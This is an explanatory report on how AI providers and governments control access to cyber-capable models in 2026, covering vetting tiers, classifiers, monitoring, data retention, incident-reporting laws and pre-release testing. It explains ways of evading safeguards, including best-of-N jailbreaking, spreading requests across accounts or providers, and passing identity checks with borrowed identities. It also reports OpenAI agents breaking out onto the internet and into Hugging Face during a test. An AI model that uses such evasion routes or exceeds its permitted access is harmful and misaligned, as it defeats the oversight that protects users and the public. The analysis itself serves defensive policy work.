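Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

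On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

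In the same announcement, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had reached two hundred, or at most about one in a thousand of them.

A week later Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions that differed mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, had fewer filters.

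### Applying for access to Mythos

In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with a scheme that gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
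| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

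Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A company's internal testing team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. The company itself attests that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its testers use, so this part of the vetting depends heavily on its honesty.

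Anthropic decides on each application, jointly with the US government for the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

An administrator at the approved organisation then gives access to particular staff. If a Red Team or Specialized customer using the API exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

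Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members need separate approval to serve customers through the programme.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures don't show how many people OpenAI has admitted. The company wanted to use objective criteria and automated identity checks, and argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

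Individuals go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, a term borrowed from banks' rules against money laundering. Since September 1, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. A user asked for code that would exploit a published flaw, to check whether a repair worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, it wrote the code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, also agreed to attack the live website.

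In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its models completed advanced security requests instead of refusing them. The rate was 1.5% for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% with Blue, and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier. Blue is meant for jobs such as checking code and analysing malware, so this score doesn't measure its general usefulness. But someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable gains almost nothing from Blue.

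Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI mentions that some may have access as an exception. Blue approval alone does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Without an exception, an independent researcher can therefore use OpenAI's strongest public model only with the standard safeguards, while Anthropic will consider the same researcher for Mythos in its Defense tier. Anthropic's scheme was the more exclusive one in April, but by December OpenAI's was harder to enter for individuals who wanted a company's strongest model with looser safeguards.

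OpenAI decides who may use its hosted models, and a paid contract doesn't guarantee access. The US government has sometimes also had a say. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had approved.

### Who is left out

**Independent researchers** can join the lower tiers but have little chance of entering the higher ones. Many people who find software flaws work alone, and they often need a working exploit to convince the software's maker that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's Defense tier allows them to confirm a flaw, but only organisations in the Red Team tier may develop exploits.

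Small firms can apply, but some will struggle to prove they qualify. Anthropic will consider a security-testing firm for its Red Team tier if the firm has an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent client work, so a skilled two-person firm that opened last month would not qualify this way.

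Most small businesses don't test their own security, so they would gain little from direct access and depend on the firms that sell them security products. In August Anthropic began letting customers use Mythos 5 through products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, since the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. That is probably true, and such products could reach far more people than individual vetting. But they do little for a researcher who wants to investigate something their designers didn't anticipate.

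**Foreign defenders** depend on decisions made in the United States. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a list of 15 countries with new Glasswing members, including Britain, France, India and Japan but none in Africa or Latin America. When a US order in June barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, the company suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a set of US organisations got Mythos back first, while the company was still negotiating access for foreign members.

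Some governments have negotiated their own access. In September OpenAI agreed to give Ukrainian teams access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Countries with less diplomatic importance may find such agreements harder to get.

### Checks on cloud customers

Vetting the users of a hosted model doesn't stop someone from renting computers and running an open-weight model on them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. A cloud company would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks.

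The rule would cover rented computing in general, so it could help investigators trace an attack run on an open model. It would also affect Americans, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A customer could still rent from a company outside the United States that didn't have to identify its customers.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but did not finalise the rule before the administration changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, but left in place a 2021 order, from the end of his first term, that called for the identity checks. The proposal appears to have gone no further. Cloud companies can check customers voluntarily, and many ask for a payment card, but a card is weak proof of who is using the computers.

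### Age limits

Age checks use much of the same technology as trusted access, which is meant to keep users from harming other people. Age checks mostly protect the users themselves, for instance from chatbots that engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for under-18s in the United States. The bill defines companions broadly, including chatbots designed to simulate friendship or therapy, but its age checks would apply to chatbots in general. As introduced, it would make providers freeze existing accounts until users supplied proof of age, such as a government ID, rather than just ticking a box.

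Providers have tried less intrusive methods. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can correct the error with an identity check. Among 1.2 billion users, even a 1% error rate would give 12 million people the wrong version.

A strict ID check would make fewer mistakes but would end anonymous use for everyone, including adults who ask about an illness or an abusive partner. Teenagers could still borrow a parent's account. A strict check is therefore easier to justify for companionship products than for a general chatbot that people also use for homework.

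### How the checks fail

An applicant can get through an identity check by using forged documents or paying somebody else to pass it, as resellers of Claude in China already do. A live selfie makes forgery harder, but it can't detect a real person lending out their identity.

Checks on organisations can also miss individuals who misuse a model. In 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use its newest models through the API. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that this did not verify each user. An honest company could pass the check and then employ someone who misused the account.

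**Stolen credentials.** An API key works for anyone who has it. Thieves find keys in published code or trick employees into handing over their logins. Hardware passkeys resist phishing because they won't work on a fake website. Anthropic makes Defense members replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. These measures shorten the life of a stolen key but don't help if an intruder controls an employee's computer.

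**Resale.** A reseller opens or buys an account and forwards other people's requests through it. The provider sees one paying customer and may not know that hundreds of people are behind it. It can look for unusually heavy use or a mixture of unrelated tasks, though a large company's account can look similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members to pass on access without permission, but they can enforce this only when they notice a breach.

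The NCSC named illegal resellers as one source of the models behind Britain's rise in AI-assisted attacks. The known resale cases appear to involve mostly ordinary accounts, so they don't show how well the stricter checks for trusted access work. Vetted accounts should be harder to obtain, but they are more valuable to criminals because models refuse fewer requests from them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

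Stricter vetting admits fewer attackers but rejects more defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that stops 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of defenders would admit 10 attackers and turn away 495 defenders. A stricter check that stops 98% of attackers and rejects 20% of defenders would admit two attackers and turn away 1,980 defenders. These numbers are invented, and the real error rates aren't public. Even two attackers could do a lot of damage if they resold their access, so vetting has to be combined with monitoring.

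### Privacy and delay

These limits improve security, but one drawback is that honest users lose privacy. They hand over identity documents, and the provider keeps records of their work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. A security team's records may include unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and is preparing a system that would let others keep the records in cloud storage they control. This reduces the danger, but large organisations are the most likely to benefit.

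Approval also takes time. Anthropic's Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, while an attacker with an open model doesn't have to wait. In August Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its filters will still block some permitted work.

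These checks are easier to justify while attackers have no equivalent model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once one of those models is openly available, the checks would mainly inconvenience honest users, and the provider should relax them.

### The power to choose

Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies that got early access could use the model to improve their products while competitors waited. Providers also have a commercial interest in limiting access, because it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for general release.

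Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would concentrate power in developers. One of Shevlane's replies was that open release doesn't necessarily help the weak. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the power to arrest people would still belong to the police. This is a fair point about surveillance software, which an employee can't use on their boss. It is less convincing for cyber defence, where a small firm can protect itself better with a good model.

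His other reply was that governments could set the rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. The 2026 schemes do this only partly. The US government helps choose the members of Anthropic's top tier, but that alone doesn't give rejected applicants a right to an explanation or an independent appeal. OpenAI's objective criteria make decisions more predictable, but OpenAI still writes the criteria.

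A government could require providers to publish their criteria, give reasons for rejections and submit disputed cases to an outside body. These requirements would add cost and might help attackers learn what to fake, so providers would need to keep some fraud checks secret. They would also do little for foreign applicants if the outside body answered only to the US government. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security company Black Duck said security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on hosted models that could suddenly disappear from the market.

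## Safeguards and monitoring while a model is in use

Most people who use a hosted model never apply for trusted access, and some who apply will pass the checks dishonestly. For both groups, the provider relies on safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware. The provider can respond at several points:

1. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to.
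2. A classifier, a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one, checks the request and the answer. If it detects a harmful task, the system blocks the answer.
3. The provider stores the request and the answer for a set time.
4. Automated systems search the stored records for signs of misuse, and staff may read what the systems flag.
5. The provider can restrict or close the account.
6. It can report the user to the police or another authority.

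A prompt that gets past the model's training still has to get past the classifier. A developer can also change a classifier without retraining the main model. In June 2026 Anthropic trained and tested a new classifier for its Fable 5 model in less than three weeks.

Providers mostly decide for themselves whether to report a user. One exception is child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI is legally required to report, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for its staff to check, even for customers whose other data it has promised not to store.

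### Fable 5's safety margin

The safeguards on Fable 5 include classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects one of these subjects, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8.

Many cybersecurity requests are useful to attackers and defenders alike, so Anthropic sorts them into four categories.

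| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water plant, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, test attacks on networks, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
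| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

No classifier sorts every request correctly. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Widening the margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only something inside the margin, such as a routine search for flaws, and leave the dangerous tasks blocked. Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

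Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions in early use. Someone planning a holiday might never notice the classifiers, but Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The update mostly helped with everyday health questions, schoolwork and some clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

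Anthropic says the alternative to diversion was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Diversion was probably better for most users, because even a biologist still got an answer from a capable model.

Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful tasks, and found none. One testing partner tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out.

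Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers used prompts to get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report led to the US order that took the model offline in June. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Better classifiers can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyber tasks, but expects it to produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

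### Rating a jailbreak

The Amazon report also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks the technique works on.
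- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add up a jailbreak's four scores and convert the total into a severity level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

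Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon technique would probably also rate at or near zero, because every older and weaker model Anthropic tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic therefore has an interest in this scoring method, which it proposed just after the US government had treated the finding as a reason to restrict Anthropic's product. The criterion is still sensible because it measures marginal risk, though it shares the problem of a baseline that rises with each release.

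Discoverability is harder to score. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, even though someone else may already have found it.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider receives one million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter would flag 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags would be false alarms.

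The filter catches 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 2%. Only 4.7% of the 20,970 total flags are for harmful requests.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the provider would need nearly 220 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would mostly be reading harmless conversations, so they might start dismissing flags too quickly. If the provider instead closed the account after every flag, about 95% of the flags that led to a closure would be false alarms.

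| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 2% | 999 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 990 | 1,998 | 33% |
| First filter, then a second check | About 940 | About 1,000 | 48% |

Reducing false alarms cuts the reviewers' work a great deal, while catching more of the harmful requests barely changes it. The last row assumes that a slower, more careful system rechecks everything the first filter flags and passes 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones to reviewers. About 20 reviewers could then handle the workload, though the second check would dismiss about 50 harmful requests that the first had caught. The second check would also help less if both systems tended to make the same mistakes.

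The problem is worst for the rarest harms. If only 10 requests in a million concerned biological weapons, the first filter would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each real one. A provider can accept that many false alarms if a flag only sends the user to a weaker model, but not if it leads to a ban or a call to the police.

### Why providers keep records

The filter in the example misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 slightly different versions of a forbidden request would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This method is called best-of-N jailbreaking.

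However, the attacker would also set off about 99 flags, while an ordinary user who sends 100 harmless requests would set off about two. A provider can easily see this difference if it looks at the whole account, but not if it checks each request separately and keeps no record of the results.

Before Fable 5, some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not normally store their requests or the answers. From June 9, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days' storage if they wanted to use its strongest models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

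According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged one. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

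A provider may not need to keep the text of conversations. Even under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, and counting flags would be enough to expose the attacker with 99 flags. The text matters more when each request looks harmless and only the combination is suspicious, as when an attacker splits an espionage campaign into routine programming tasks. It also helps a provider investigate new jailbreaks and correct false alarms.

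Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, said they couldn't use the models on these terms. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the records for misuse, but they send any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

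Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says eligible customers would have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. Anthropic had argued that it needed stored data to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so it accepted weaker monitoring of these customers in the meantime.

The customer also has to review the flags, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to find the thief. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, so the system's effectiveness depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts.

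OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which tells the company the type and severity of a suspected problem but doesn't share the conversation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the conversation to appeal. This works better when a customer is dishonest, but OpenAI may have to act on an automated judgement that its staff can't check.

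### Exchanging threat information

A banned user can move to another provider, much as Z.ai switched to copying models that had weaker safeguards. Providers can make this harder by warning each other and the authorities about what they find.

After the June order, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let the government test the safeguards it builds in response. Anthropic also gives the government its threat reports before publishing them, and will take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws set up under an executive order of June 2. These commitments are voluntary and don't cover other governments whose citizens or companies might be harmed.

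Information about techniques is the easiest to share. Amazon's researchers tested a model from Anthropic, a competitor, and found a weakness, which Anthropic fixed. Anthropic has also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

Sharing the identities of suspected users could prevent more harm, but it is riskier. In the example, 95% of flags are false, so a shared blacklist based on flags alone could shut thousands of innocent people out of every major service at once. Providers should share identities only after a person has investigated.

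### Duties to report incidents

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
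| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

According to the National Law Review, the "critical safety incidents" covered by SB 53 include unauthorised access to a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls also counts, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

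If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law, as published on CounselStack, also allows members of the public to report incidents. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

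New York defines an incident similarly. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting one, which also drops to 24 hours when the risk is imminent. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

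Article 55 covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It sets no reporting deadline in days, but companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice agree to send a first report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

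California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations to train, so the company may not have to report incidents involving them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

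Very little is known about what developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027.

During an internal security test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. It was the best-known incident of the year, but in August a state official told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all. Most of the law's categories probably didn't apply because no one had been hurt. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is injured.

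The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it and gave outside investigators access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities much earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

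*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computers, even if no one is injured. A small state office would have more reports to sort through, but break-ins by AI models are still rare enough that it should manage. Shortening the 15-day reporting deadline would also help, since a model can break into a simulated company network in hours.

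### What monitoring can't see

None of these systems covers downloaded weights that people run privately. The incident laws can still require the developer to report serious harm it learns of, for instance from a victim or the police, but it may never find out.

Monitoring of hosted models also has gaps. The attacker who sent 100 versions of a request could spread them over 50 accounts. Each account would then trigger about two flags, as many as an ordinary user who sends 100 harmless requests. To link the accounts, a provider has to compare them, for instance by payment details or similar wording, which is harder when access is resold.

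Comparing accounts won't help if the attacker uses several AI providers. One provider might receive a request to tidy up some code and another a question about how a company's network is arranged, and neither would look suspicious on its own. To connect the two, providers would have to pool their customers' conversations, which would be much more intrusive than anything they do now.

### The objection from privacy

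People ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble and unpublished work. They may stop asking if they think a stranger could read the conversation or the provider might pass it to a government. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that storing data for safety monitoring could expose it to governments.

The base-rate problem strengthens this objection. If reviewers read everything the first filter flagged, they would read 19,980 harmless requests a day to find 990 harmful ones.

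Deleting records after 30 days limits how much a thief could steal or a court could demand. It also prevents an investigator from reviewing a six-month campaign, except for the parts that a system had already flagged. Anthropic's log of access to conversations discourages staff from reading them out of curiosity, but customers who can't see the log have to trust the company to act on it. Eligible organisations can ask to see the log.

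Ordinary consumers have the least protection. A large bank can keep its own records and encryption keys, while someone with a personal account has to accept the provider's storage. The bank has stronger legal reasons to ask for this control, but the individual's conversations may be just as sensitive. Governments could limit storage and staff access for all users, and require a court order before a provider hands over a conversation, except in emergencies.

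Governments could also ask providers for totals instead of conversations. California's annual summary will give totals for serious incidents. A similar rule for everyday monitoring could require each provider to publish how many conversations it flagged, how many its staff read, how many accounts it closed and how many users won an appeal. It could also require the share of reviewed conversations that turned out to be harmful, which would show whether the real figure is closer to 5% or 50%.

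## Testing and approval before release

Testing before release can reveal a dangerous capability earlier than monitoring, which begins only once people have the model. Before release, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model or withhold it.

OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two outside researchers had already released their own copy in August. OpenAI chose its release timetable without government involvement.

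### From threshold to decision

A testing scheme needs a threshold to determine which models to test. Laws mostly use the number of training operations, which a developer can estimate in advance. But a fixed number becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A threshold based on capabilities avoids this problem, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold.

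Evaluators then measure the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. To measure capabilities, they switch the safeguards off and give the model tools and many attempts, because a hurried test can miss capabilities that a patient attacker would find. To test the safeguards, they try to jailbreak the version that the public will get.

If the model is weak at dangerous tasks, or its safeguards hold, the developer can release it widely. Otherwise the developer can delay the release while fixing the safeguards, or offer the model only to vetted users. If the developer plans to publish the weights, good safeguards offer much less protection, because users can remove them.

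### CAISI and the order of June 2

The main US testing centre is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It relies on agreements with developers to get unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them. Days later, CAISI staff were ordered to take down the web page about the new agreements, with no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

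President Trump's executive order of June 2 created a separate process. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
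2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this using the classified benchmark.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

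The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so unusual skill at designing biological viruses would not qualify a model. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because it only stops officials from using that section as their legal basis. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control over exports, which the department used against Anthropic's models the same month.

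The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the new process rather than CAISI, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department. Later in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with two senior White House officials. Pausing publication leaves the public more dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

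### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

The government asked for a restricted release before the framework was ready. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview would include 20 partners.

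It isn't entirely clear who chose the partners. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. But Quartz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving customers individually. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. These accounts could all describe the same arrangement, in which the government could in effect keep a customer off the list.

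In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the company's "Critical" category for cyber capabilities. When testers tried the model on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own safeguards, equivalent to running about 80 chips for a year.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the release as approved by the government, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

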